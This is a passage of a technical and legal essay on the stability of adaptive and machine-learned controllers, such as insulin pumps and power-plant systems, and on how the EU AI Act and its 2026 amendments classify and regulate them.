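Suppose the estimator has to learn three things: the natural decay (truly 0.9), the sensitivity (truly 0.1) and any constant influence such as exercise (truly zero). A patient with a decay of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.02 and a constant influence of 24 would produce exactly the same records:

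0.5y + 0.02 × 5(60 − y) + 24 = 0.4y + 30

The pump calculates insulin from glucose, so the two always move together and no amount of such data can separate their effects. If the controller adopts the wrong model of the patient and then tries to remove the whole error in one step, it sets K to 0.5/0.02 = 25. For the real patient, the multiplier becomes 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6, and the loop diverges. More generally, Anderson (2005) explains in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that a model identified under one controller is reliable only for a limited range of other controllers, so a change the algorithm recommends may itself cause instability.

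Every model also leaves out some behaviour, usually fast effects such as the lag of a valve. Engineers call what is left out unmodelled dynamics. The designer of a fixed controller allows for it by keeping the gain well below the level at which it would matter, but an adaptive controller can raise its own gain past that level. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the assumptions behind the standard proofs, including that the exact delay, a limit on the complexity of the process and the direction of its first response are all known. Real processes seldom meet all of these assumptions.

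### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated what happened when the proofs' assumptions were slightly wrong. Their designer believes that the process follows

dy/dt = −y + 2u

where y is the output and u the command to the actuator. The true process also has a fast, heavily damped lag between u and y, with transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The lag passes slow commands almost unchanged and delays fast ones. The controller is

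u = k_r · r + k_y · y

where r is the target. It adjusts both gains to make the output follow an ideal response, dy/dt = −3y + 3r. Without the lag, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would achieve this exactly. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by the signal that each gain acts on, and moves the gain in proportion to the product.

| Target r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Settles |
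| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second the loop delays a wave by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error. The last two runs are more worrying because the disturbance needs no special frequency to cause instability. It appears in both the measured output and the error, and the adjustment rule multiplies the two. The product of two matching waves has a positive average, so k_y drifts in one direction while the output looks calm. Once k_y passes about −17, the neglected lag makes the loop unstable.

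Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure varies with the inverse square of the disturbance remaining in the output. A disturbance a tenth as large therefore takes about a hundred times as long to cause the failure, so a test of fixed length may end before the failure occurs. They reported the same behaviour in other adaptive designs, including the self-tuning regulator that Karl Johan Åström developed with Björn Wittenmark.

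Åström replied in a commentary printed with the paper that the fault lay in fitting two gains to data that could determine only one. The output settles exactly on a constant target whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. Gains of 1.5 and −1 satisfy this condition, as do 10.5 and −10, and disturbances can push the gains along the line between them. He recommended checking whether the signals are informative and, if they are not, either adding small test variations or switching adaptation off.

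The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice. An insulin pump can seldom use test variations, and no designer can choose the disturbances. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted these algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability. Twenty years later, Anderson explained the counterexample and its remedies but still thought practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control.

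### Limits on the settings

Most of the repairs changed the adjustment rule. One variant stops adapting when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. Another, called σ-modification, adds a leak that constantly pulls the estimate back towards a starting value. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) gives an example in which a lasting disturbance makes the estimate rise without end and the control signal slowly grow with it. Adding the leak prevents this, but it also introduces a bias because it pulls on correct estimates too.

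The easiest repair to check is a hard limit, which engineers call projection. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, applied one to Rohrs's process. They let the feedback gain adapt but kept its size below 16.7, just under the point of instability. With the target signal that had destabilised the original design, the gain took 1,377.5 seconds to reach the region near its limit, and everything stayed bounded. When they removed the limit, the simulation became unstable. Even with the limit, the gain did not always settle. With a constant target of 10, it stayed bounded but kept moving in and out of the region near its limit.

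Setting the limit at 16.7 requires knowing the lag that was supposed to be unmodelled. Rohrs and colleagues also tried a less damped lag, 100/(s² + 8s + 100). If the rest of the process stays the same, the largest safe gain is about 4.4 by a standard stability calculation. A controller with the 16.7 limit could then drift into instability while staying within that limit.

The insulin example shows this with simpler numbers. Suppose b is known to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, and the software keeps K between 0 and 9. Then bK lies between 0 and 1.8, so the multiplier 0.9 − bK stays between −0.9 and 0.9 whatever the learner does. At each step, the distance between glucose and the level at which it would settle shrinks by at least a tenth. The snack that earlier pushed K to 20 could now push it only to 9. With b = 0.1, the multiplier would then be zero and the loop would be stable.

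A stable controller can still control glucose poorly. Every change in K moves the level at which glucose would settle, so an erratic learner could keep glucose from ever settling. If glucose starts at 180 mg/dL with a target of 120, and nothing else disturbs it, the limits guarantee only that it stays between 72 and 180. The calculation is this easy only because the model has one variable. With two or more, switching between settings that are each stable can make a system unstable.

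If b rises to 0.4, the guarantee no longer holds. At K = 9 the multiplier is −2.7, and even K = 5, well inside the limit, gives −1.1 and the growing swings of the original example. The software has obeyed its limits and the algebra is correct, but the proof assumed that b would not exceed 0.2. A reviewer should ask where that figure came from and how often real patients exceed it. Lowering the cap on K to 4.5 would cover b = 0.4, but glucose would settle higher in the least sensitive wearers, at about 138 instead of 131 when b = 0.05.

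### Proofs of stability

For larger systems, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction roughly fits this definition. If such a function exists, the system must settle, so engineers don't have to simulate every path it might take. For the pump with a constant K inside the limits, the squared distance from the settling level is a Lyapunov function, because each step multiplies it by at most 0.81.

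In an adaptive loop V has to include the error in the settings as well. Let e be the difference between the output and the ideal response, x the measured output, and θ the difference between the setting and its ideal value. In the simplest case

de/dt = −3e + θx

Take V = e²/2 + θ²/(2γ), where γ is the speed of adaptation. If the controller changes its setting at the rate −γxe, the terms containing θ cancel, which leaves

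dV/dt = −3e²

V can never rise, so neither error can grow without limit. But V stops falling once e reaches zero, even if θ is still large. The proof therefore guarantees good tracking but not correct settings. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider this essential for real-time control, because the controller can behave safely before it has finished learning.

An unmodelled effect η adds the term eη to dV/dt. When e is small compared with η, V can rise, and the setting can drift as it did in Rohrs's simulations. Designers of fixed controllers allow for such effects with a stability margin, such as how far the gain can rise before the loop fails. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, practically meaningful margins for adaptive systems were long an open problem. The thesis offers a solution for linear processes whose internal variables can all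 be measured, a condition that a patient's body does not meet.

It is even harder to show that a controller is safe if it learns during use. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that many adaptive designs with deep neural networks adjust only the last layer, because this keeps the proof manageable. Few proofs cover networks that also adjust the inner layers.

### Verifying neural networks

A frozen learned controller doesn't drift, but its formula is usually too complicated for anyone to find V by hand. Researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as V. A program called a verifier then checks the conditions over a whole region, including the points between the training examples. If it finds a state where V doesn't fall, researchers add that state to the training data, then repeat the training and checking until the verifier finds no more such states.

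In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained two neural networks each for an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. One network controls the system, and the other represents a Lyapunov function, V, which should keep falling as the system approaches its target. Training both networks from random starting values often failed, so they first taught the controller to imitate a conventional one. The verifier divided the region of operating states into boxes and calculated the worst possible change in V for each. They excluded a small zone around the target, where V falls too slowly to check reliably with numerical methods. The result can therefore show that the system comes close to its target, but not that it settles exactly there.

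*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the region along the lines where the network's internal units switch on or off. V has a constant slope within each piece, which makes the check much easier. In a two-variable illustration, a network with eight units produced 16 pieces, and the verifier found violations in ten of them. Hyperlyve maps the pieces more than 150 times as fast as competing tools and proved stability for systems that other leading verifiers could not handle. But Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that the checking problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

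*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include a benchmark with a neural controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone is close enough to it.

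These examples have between two and about six variables. A detailed model of glucose regulation has about a dozen, and the coal-fired units that DeepThermal helps run have several times as many. Verification can already help with a small learned controller in a well-understood device, but it can do little for a whole power station. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so a controller that learns online would need a new proof after every update.

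### Monitors, fallback controllers and safety filters

If nobody can prove that a learned controller is safe, a designer can pair it with a simpler, conventional one. Schöning and colleagues describe two layouts. In the first, both controllers run side by side, and a switch hands control to the conventional one when a measurement crosses a threshold. In the second, the conventional controller sets the command, and the learned one can adjust it up or down only within a fixed limit. They consider the second layout testable to the standard functional safety requires, because the learned controller's influence has a known maximum.

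In the first layout, it is hard to decide when to switch to the fallback controller. The switch has to happen while that controller can still recover, which may be well before anything looks wrong. An insulin pump, for example, can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already in the body. A threshold that is too cautious also causes harm, as false alarms did in the Tandem Mobi recalls. The monitor also needs its own sensor, or the same false reading will reach both it and the controller.

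A safety filter checks each command separately by predicting its result. If the predicted result is safe, the filter passes the command; otherwise, it substitutes the nearest safe one. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that predictive filters use a method from model predictive control, and that simple thresholds are easier to transfer between applications but restrict what the learned system can do.

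In the insulin example, a filter might have to keep glucose at or above 70, which means keeping y at or below 110. If y is now 60 and the filter's model limits b to at most 0.2, the filter allows up to 280 units of extra insulin, because 0.9 × 60 + 0.2 × 280 = 110. The units are arbitrary, so 280 isn't a real dose. If b is actually 0.4, the same dose raises y to 166 and lowers glucose to 14. A filter can restrain a controller without any information about how the controller works, but it needs a correct model of the patient. A real filter would also have to predict glucose hours ahead, because insulin keeps working for hours.

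### Simulated patients

Computer models of patients let developers try a controller on thousands of days of meals and illness without risking anyone's health. The best known is the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. Its original version had 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. In January 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin algorithms, but not for human studies.

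Simulation is useful for testing adaptive controllers because a developer can run it long enough to expose slow drift, and can repeat one disturbance with many different starting estimates. But the virtual patients have to change in ways that make the controller adapt, or the test reveals little about how it copes with change. The original simulator kept each patient's insulin sensitivity constant, and a 2018 version added variation over the day.

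If none of the 300 virtual patients has a severe low, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to patients like those in the simulator and to the developer's chosen scenarios. If the developer also used the simulator to train or tune the controller, the same simulator errors affect both the controller and its test, so the result is weaker evidence. Running more virtual patients will not reveal the effects of a leaking tube or an illness that the simulator omits.

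### Frozen or self-tuning?

Engineers can test a frozen learned controller as sold, and the results remain valid as long as its hardware and software stay the same. But tests cover only the situations that someone tried, and a network's weights seldom give engineers a reason to expect good behaviour in situations that fall between those tested. The controller's surroundings can also change. For example, a boiler may burn coal that differs from the coal in the controller's training records, and a frozen controller cannot adjust.

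A self-tuning controller is easier to inspect but harder to test. Without limits on its settings, a successful test shows only how the controller behaved with the settings it reached. Because the settings have a physical meaning, an engineer can set sensible limits for them. In the insulin example, checking the highest and lowest values of b and K covers every combination in between. A device can also record each change in K, so investigators can later see whether a bad estimate came before an injury.

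Whether machine learning produced a controller doesn't determine how well its safety can be shown. A self-tuning pump with narrow, well-supported limits can be easier to assess than a large frozen network, though a pump with no limits on its tuning can be harder to assess than a small verified network. An unrestricted online-learning controller is the hardest case, because its weights are difficult to interpret and also change. For safety-critical uses, designers can let it make only limited adjustments to a conventional controller, or freeze each new version and test it before it takes control.

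## Which controllers does the EU AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest product requirements to a controller only if the controller is an AI system and is high-risk. Whether it is an AI system depends on how it arrives at its commands. Its risk classification depends on what happens when it fails and on what checks other EU law already requires for the product it is part of. The Act does not cover a controller that is not an AI system, however dangerous it may be, and imposes almost no duties for an AI controller that is not high-risk.

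### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission adopted on 29 July 2025, discuss each element in turn.

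An ordinary electronic thermostat has nearly all the elements of the Act's definition of an AI system. It runs on a chip, switches the heating without human help, has a target temperature as its objective and changes the temperature of a room. Its command to the boiler counts as a "decision", because the Commission uses that word for an outcome a system produces without human intervention.

Whether a controller adapts doesn't determine whether the Act covers it. The Act's definition provides that an AI system "may" adapt, and the European Commission reads this to mean that a system can qualify without adapting. A learned controller that stopped learning before sale can therefore still be covered, and a self-tuning controller isn't covered merely because it adapts.

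The remaining question under the Act's definition of an AI system is whether a controller "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes AI from software "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It describes inference as both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. The techniques that enable inference are machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission considers inference to occur mainly while a system is being built, so how engineers made a controller can matter more than what it does once installed.

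The Commission then lists four groups of systems that it regards as outside the definition, although some of them infer in a narrow way: systems for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (practical rules for finding a good enough answer) and simple prediction. None of its examples is a medical or industrial controller, so a manufacturer has to argue by analogy. The guidelines make clear whether the definition covers four of the six kinds of controller, but not the other two.

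| Kind | AI system? | Main reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | People wrote the formula and chose the settings | Machine learning chose the settings |
| Gain-scheduled | No | People wrote every setting and the switching rule | Machine learning filled in the table |
| Model predictive | Uncertain | Optimisation appears among both the AI techniques and the exclusions | The model came from machine learning |
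| Self-tuning | Uncertain, probably not in the simplest cases | The estimator resembles ordinary regression | The estimator is complex, or trained |
| Frozen learned | Yes | Machine learning produced it | It only imitates an established optimiser |
| Online-learning | Yes | Machine learning produced it and continues in use | The learning rule is very simple |

Fixed and gain-scheduled controllers match the Commission's description of basic data processing, which is software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules. The description also requires that no "learning, reasoning or modelling" took place at any stage of the system's life, so it may not cover a PID controller whose gains were set by a neural network before use. It is still most sensible to treat such a controller as outside the Act, because the Commission also excludes machine learning that only estimates parameters for established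 physics models.

Frozen learned controllers are the easiest to include. The Commission counts reinforcement learning as machine learning and gives the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. If they were used in the EU, the controller at the Yokkaichi distillation column and the combustion policies that Zhan and colleagues trained for coal-fired power stations would be AI systems. They would pass this first test even if an operator approved every valve movement, because outputs under Article 3(1) include recommendations as well as decisions.

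### Model predictive controllers

The European Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A model predictive controller uses optimisation, and its model is knowledge encoded by engineers. On this reading, it is an AI system even if no part of it was trained on data.

Newer legislation lends some support. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and added an annex of codes for notified bodies, the organisations that check products before sale. Each code stands for a type of AI system that a notified body may be competent to assess, and one covers "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The amended Article 10 also provides for high-risk AI systems developed without training a model, and applies its data-quality rules only to the data used to test them. Legislators evidently believe that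 untrained AI systems exist, but it doesn't follow that every optimiser is one.

The case for exclusion rests on two other passages in the guidelines. In the first, the Commission says that systems which improve or speed up established optimisation methods do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of settled use as a sign of this. Process plants have used model predictive control since the 1970s. In the second, the Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which looks several moves ahead, scores the possible positions and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. A model predictive insulin pump also looks several steps ahead, scores the predicted results and picks the best first step, so it is hard to explain why the pump would be an AI system if the chess program is not.

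Taken literally, the optimisation exclusion might also have the strange effect of leaving a neural network outside the Act while the hand-built algorithm it replaced is inside. The exclusion covers systems that assist or approximate an optimiser, but does not mention the optimiser itself. One of the Commission's examples is a machine-learning model that approximates functions in an optimisation problem while maintaining performance. The 11-kilobyte neural network that Pryor and colleagues trained fits that description well, since it reproduces nearly all the doses of a model predictive algorithm.

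A court would probably not accept that result. Recital 12 lists machine learning first among the techniques that enable inference, and in the Commission's other examples of the exclusion, machine learning plays a supporting role, such as speeding up part of a weather simulation. A network that sets a person's insulin dose isn't in a supporting role. Still, a manufacturer could argue for the exclusion in good faith and quote the Commission's own words in support.

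### Self-tuning controllers

The simplified insulin pump shows why self-tuning is difficult to classify. When the wearer's sensitivity to insulin rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the pump cut its gain from 5 to 1.25. If glucose fell by 50 against a target of 60, the pump would deliver 50 units of extra insulin with the old gain and 12.5 with the new one. This matches the European Commission's description of adaptiveness, in which a system gives different results for the same inputs after it has changed. The pump has also derived a model from data, which recital 12 treats as a mark of inference.

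The Commission excludes some systems that adjust themselves, but only where the adjustments improve computational performance. It contrasts these with adjustments to a system's decision-making model made "in an intelligent way". A new gain certainly changes the pump's decision-making, but the guidelines don't help determine whether dividing 0.5 by an estimate counts as intelligent.

There are also good arguments that the Act does not cover self-tuning controllers. The estimator in a basic self-tuning controller repeats a linear regression with each new reading, and the Commission names linear regression among the well-established methods that fall outside the definition of an AI system. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even where they are technically machine learning, and machine learning that estimates parameters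 for a physics model, which is close to what a self-tuning boiler controller does.

The phrase about rules "defined solely by natural persons" does not make clear whether the Act covers self-tuning controllers. Engineers define the rule by which such a controller changes its gain, but not the gain itself. If defining that rule were enough to exclude a controller, the Act would exclude every online-learning controller, because engineers also define the rule that updates a neural network's weights. If it were not enough, the Act would cover even the simplest self-tuning loop.

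The Commission avoids both outcomes by excluding very simple learning and including complex learning. This works at the ends of the scale. A pump that estimates one number with an obvious physical meaning is probably not an AI system, while one that retrains thousands of weights is. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe some designs that fall in between, in which a deep neural network adapts only its last layer. Adapting that layer is mathematically close to linear regression, but machine learning produced the layers beneath it during the building phase, which probably brings the whole controller within the Act.

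This doubt affects products already in wide use. Most of the commercial insulin systems that Kadiyala and colleagues compared adapt to the wearer, and some of these also use model predictive control, so their manufacturers face the two hardest questions in the definition together.

### How much weight the guidelines carry

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of what it covers or excludes is possible.

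Two exclusions in the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system look vulnerable in court. One treats long use as a sign that a method is not AI, and the other excludes a system because its performance is modest. Recital 12 gives them some support by distinguishing AI from "simpler traditional software systems", but Article 3(1) does not exempt methods for being old or weak. The systems that meet either criterion can also change over time. Reinforcement learning, for example, will eventually have been in settled use for many years. Modest performance is also an odd reason to leave a controller out of a safety law, because a crude estimator can produce the same overdose as a sophisticated one.

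If a manufacturer follows the guidelines and a court later disagrees with them, it has been selling a product without the required assessment. That is a bigger risk than treating a doubtful controller as an AI system, where a mistake only wastes money on unnecessary documents. Large companies can afford that caution more easily than small ones.

### When a controller is a safety component

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require third-party conformity assessment.

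A controller counts as a product itself if it is sold separately, has its own purpose and is directly subject to one of the listed laws. One example is a dosing app that is legally a medical device, and it doesn't matter whether such an app is a safety component. For a controller built into a larger product, whether it is a safety component is usually decisive.

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. Manufacturers state the intended purpose, so they largely control whether a component meets the first criterion, while the second depends on what the device can do. A built-in controller that automates insulin dosing exists to treat diabetes, not to prevent accidents,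 but it meets the second criterion because a malfunction can kill the wearer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that adjusts the combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Although saving fuel isn't a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a failure of the system could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, provided that the worst result of a failure is discomfort or a higher bill.

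Most smart thermostats fall into the same category as the scheduler. But the European Commission mentions thermostats among the devices whose classification may depend on the design and on whether children or vulnerable people will foreseeably use them. A thermostat that could leave a frail person in an unheated flat during a cold spell may be an exception.

In the draft, the Commission counts "performance instability or drift" as a form of malfunction, so a self-tuning controller whose estimates drift until the loop oscillates would have malfunctioned even if its software ran as written. The Commission also requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm and asks what a failure would do "in the product context".

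That second point raises the question of whether independent safeguards affect a controller's classification. At Yokkaichi, the controller could not override the plant's interlocks. Similarly, if a gas burner has a separate device that cuts the fuel when combustion goes wrong, a failure of the AI system may never harm the people in the house. The draft's wording suggests that a maker could take an AI controller out of the high-risk category by adding such a safeguard. This would reward good engineering, provided that the safeguard works. The tank at Buncefield also had an independent switch, but it still overflowed. An authority reviewing such a claim would need evidence that the safeguard has its own sensor and that somebody tests it.

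The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers the Commission's AI Act work up to 24 November, does not list final classification guidelines among the main developments. Like the guidelines on the definition, the draft is not binding, and it quotes Article 3(14) as it stood before the July amendments.

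### Does "performance optimisation" escape?

The July amendments were meant to narrow the category of safety components. Under Recital 7 of the Omnibus, safety functions do not include functions related solely to user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. A new Article 6(1a) makes this a rule by providing that AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of those functions are not safety components.

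Article 6(1b) limits this exemption. "Notwithstanding" the exemption, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Without this limit, the exemption could cover almost every controller, since a boiler controller automates the boiler and a combustion controller optimises its performance. The recital's list defines only the first way of qualifying as a safety component and does not affect the second. If the recital and the article did conflict, the article would prevail, because the Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override the provisions it introduces. The gas burner in the Commission's example would therefore still qualify after the amendments, and the heating scheduler still would not.

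The drafting leaves one gap, for AI systems that endanger only property. Article 3(14) protects people and property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An AI system might only optimise the efficiency of an unstaffed plant, where its failure could wreck expensive equipment but hurt nobody. It meets the general definition of a safety component because its failure endangers property. Article 6(1a) arguably then excludes it as performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) doesn't bring it back. But the text also supports the view that anything that can wreck a plant is a safety-related aspect, so Article 6(1a) never applied.

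Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. They warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could put AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category. The current text clearly covers such a system because its intended purpose is to prevent collisions. The example also shows why the law needs to cover components by their intended purpose as well as by the danger their failure causes. A manufacturer might claim that a failed emergency brake endangers nobody because the driver is no worse off than on a forklift without one, but the brake would still qualify by its intended purpose.

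AI systems in power and heating plants can also count as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. That description would include an AI monitor that shuts down a turbine but not the controller that runs the turbine. The new Article 6(1b) makes the controller's exclusion less certain, because it applies to the whole Act and contains no such limit.

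### Which products need a third-party assessment

The second condition in Article 6(1) depends on the older product laws listed in Annex I, each of which specifies how a manufacturer must show that its product complies. The manufacturer may do this alone for simple, low-risk products, but for others a notified body must examine the design, the production or both. EU law on gas appliances requires a notified body to examine each type of appliance, so the burner in the Commission's example also meets this condition.

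A thermostat with a wireless connection usually doesn't qualify as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission notes that EU radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves. A notified body may still have to check how the device uses the radio spectrum, but under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment doesn't count if the law requires it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. Before July 2026, someone could have argued that the spectrum check was enough to make the thermostat high-risk.

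Some laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply with a law, and otherwise require it to use a notified body. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that the choice of procedure doesn't change the product's classification, so a product can be high-risk even if the manufacturer could

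avoid a third-party assessment. The amended Article 43(3) supports this, because it allows the manufacturer of a high-risk product to keep assessing it without a notified body as long as harmonised standards or official common specifications also cover all of the Act's technical requirements. That provision would be pointless if having the choice already took a product out of the high-risk category.

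Until the standards exist, the choice is largely theoretical. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out, with the rest still in development.

### What high-risk status requires

The maker of a high-risk AI system must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and give users adequate instructions. The system must record events automatically, allow effective human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

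Much of this resembles what makers of dangerous products already do. Record-keeping may add the most for an adaptive controller, because a bad estimate is otherwise hard to detect after an injury. Article 12 requires logs that help identify when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially. Human oversight has to work differently than it does in, for example, recruitment software, because nobody can approve a dose every five minutes through the night. In practice, oversight means alarms, limits that a person sets, and a way to switch to manual delivery.

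Article 15(4) requires makers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. The article calls these "feedback loops" and also requires measures to mitigate them. The drafters probably had in mind systems such as predictive policing software, which sends officers to a district, receives more crime reports from it and counts those reports as evidence for its original prediction.

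A closed-loop controller's outputs always influence its later inputs, and no maker could eliminate that influence without eliminating the controller. The feedback-loop duty in Article 15(4) therefore makes sense for controllers only if it concerns errors that are fed back through the loop. For example, an insulin pump can learn a wrong model of its wearer from records of its own dosing. Limiting the settings, pausing learning when the data are uninformative and adding an independent backup controller would all be reasonable ways to comply. Article 15(4) also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

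Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A system that continues to learn may change after it is approved, but those changes do not count as a substantial modification if the maker determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

It is debatable what a maker has to determine in advance. It can't list every future value of a gain. Describing only the learning rule, on the grounds that this determines in advance whatever the rule produces, seems too little, because the Act also requires the documentation to cover changes in performance and explain how the system will stay compliant. Performance is hard to predict from a learning rule with no limits, as the Rohrs counterexample showed.

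A better reading may be that a change is determined if the maker has stated its limits and how the device will perform within them. The maker of the simplified pump could state that the gain K will stay between 0 and 9, that this keeps the loop stable for any sensitivity between 0.05 and 0.2, and that the pump will stop adapting and sound an alarm outside that range. An assessor can check each statement. If the wearer's sensitivity doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the fall in K from 5 to 2.5 would be a determined change. If the maker later raised the upper limit on K to 20, that would be a new change, and the maker would need to assess whether it was substantial. On this reading, a self-tuning controller with a few meaningful settings satisfies Article 43(4) more easily than a neural network that adjusts all its weights, because the network's maker would struggle to say how the device would perform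 across any range of weights.

People other than the original maker can take on these duties. According to the European Commission, anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of its provider, the Act's term for the party responsible for bringing a system to market. Suppose a supplier sells software that advises boiler operators on fuel and air settings, and a plant engineer later connects it directly to the valves. The software hasn't changed, but its settings now take effect without an operator's decision. If a failure could now hurt someone and the other conditions hold, the plant's owner may have become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

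### Section A, Section B and the dates

Annex I sorts the product laws into two lists, and how the Act applies to a controller depends on which list covers its product. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, which include those on medical devices, gas appliances, pressure equipment, lifts and toys. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B laws, such as aircraft, cars and trains, and the substantive requirements have to come from the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and a dispute continues over whether medical devices should move too.

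The lists can treat similar controllers differently. The Act's requirements on logging, oversight and feedback loops apply directly to an AI system that regulates a gas burner, but they apply to one that regulates the speed of a press only in whatever form the Commission writes into machinery law. Both may be high-risk, since Article 6(1) covers products under either list.

Even products covered by Section A may face fewer requirements. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where an existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply. The overall level of protection must not fall.

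The Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, take effect on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Legislators said they delayed the rules because standards were late and member states were slow to appoint national authorities. Until those dates, a manufacturer can sell a learned controller in the EU without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, though ordinary product law still applies in full.

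### Designs already on the market

Many controllers will stay exempt well after 2028. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus explains that the exemption applies to the type and model, not to the individual unit. If a company lawfully sells one pump of a given model in July 2028, it can keep making and selling that model in 2035 without meeting any of the high-risk obligations. The exemption has no end date except for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't say whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, which could matter a great deal for equipment such as ventilators and infusion pumps.

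Under Recital 39, the exemption lasts "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". It is unclear how this condition applies to controllers that change themselves. A self-tuning pump changes its settings every day, and an online-learning controller may have entirely different weights after a year.

The most natural reading is that a device's design consists of what its maker fixed: the estimator, the formula, the limits and the learning rule. On this reading, adjustments that the device makes within these do not change its design. Recital 177 of the AI Act supports this reading, because it equates a significant change of design with a substantial modification, and changes that a maker foresaw and assessed are not substantial modifications. The analogy is imperfect because a device sold before August 2028 never went through an assessment under the Act, so there may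 be no document listing the changes its maker foresaw. An authority would then have to reconstruct them from older technical files.

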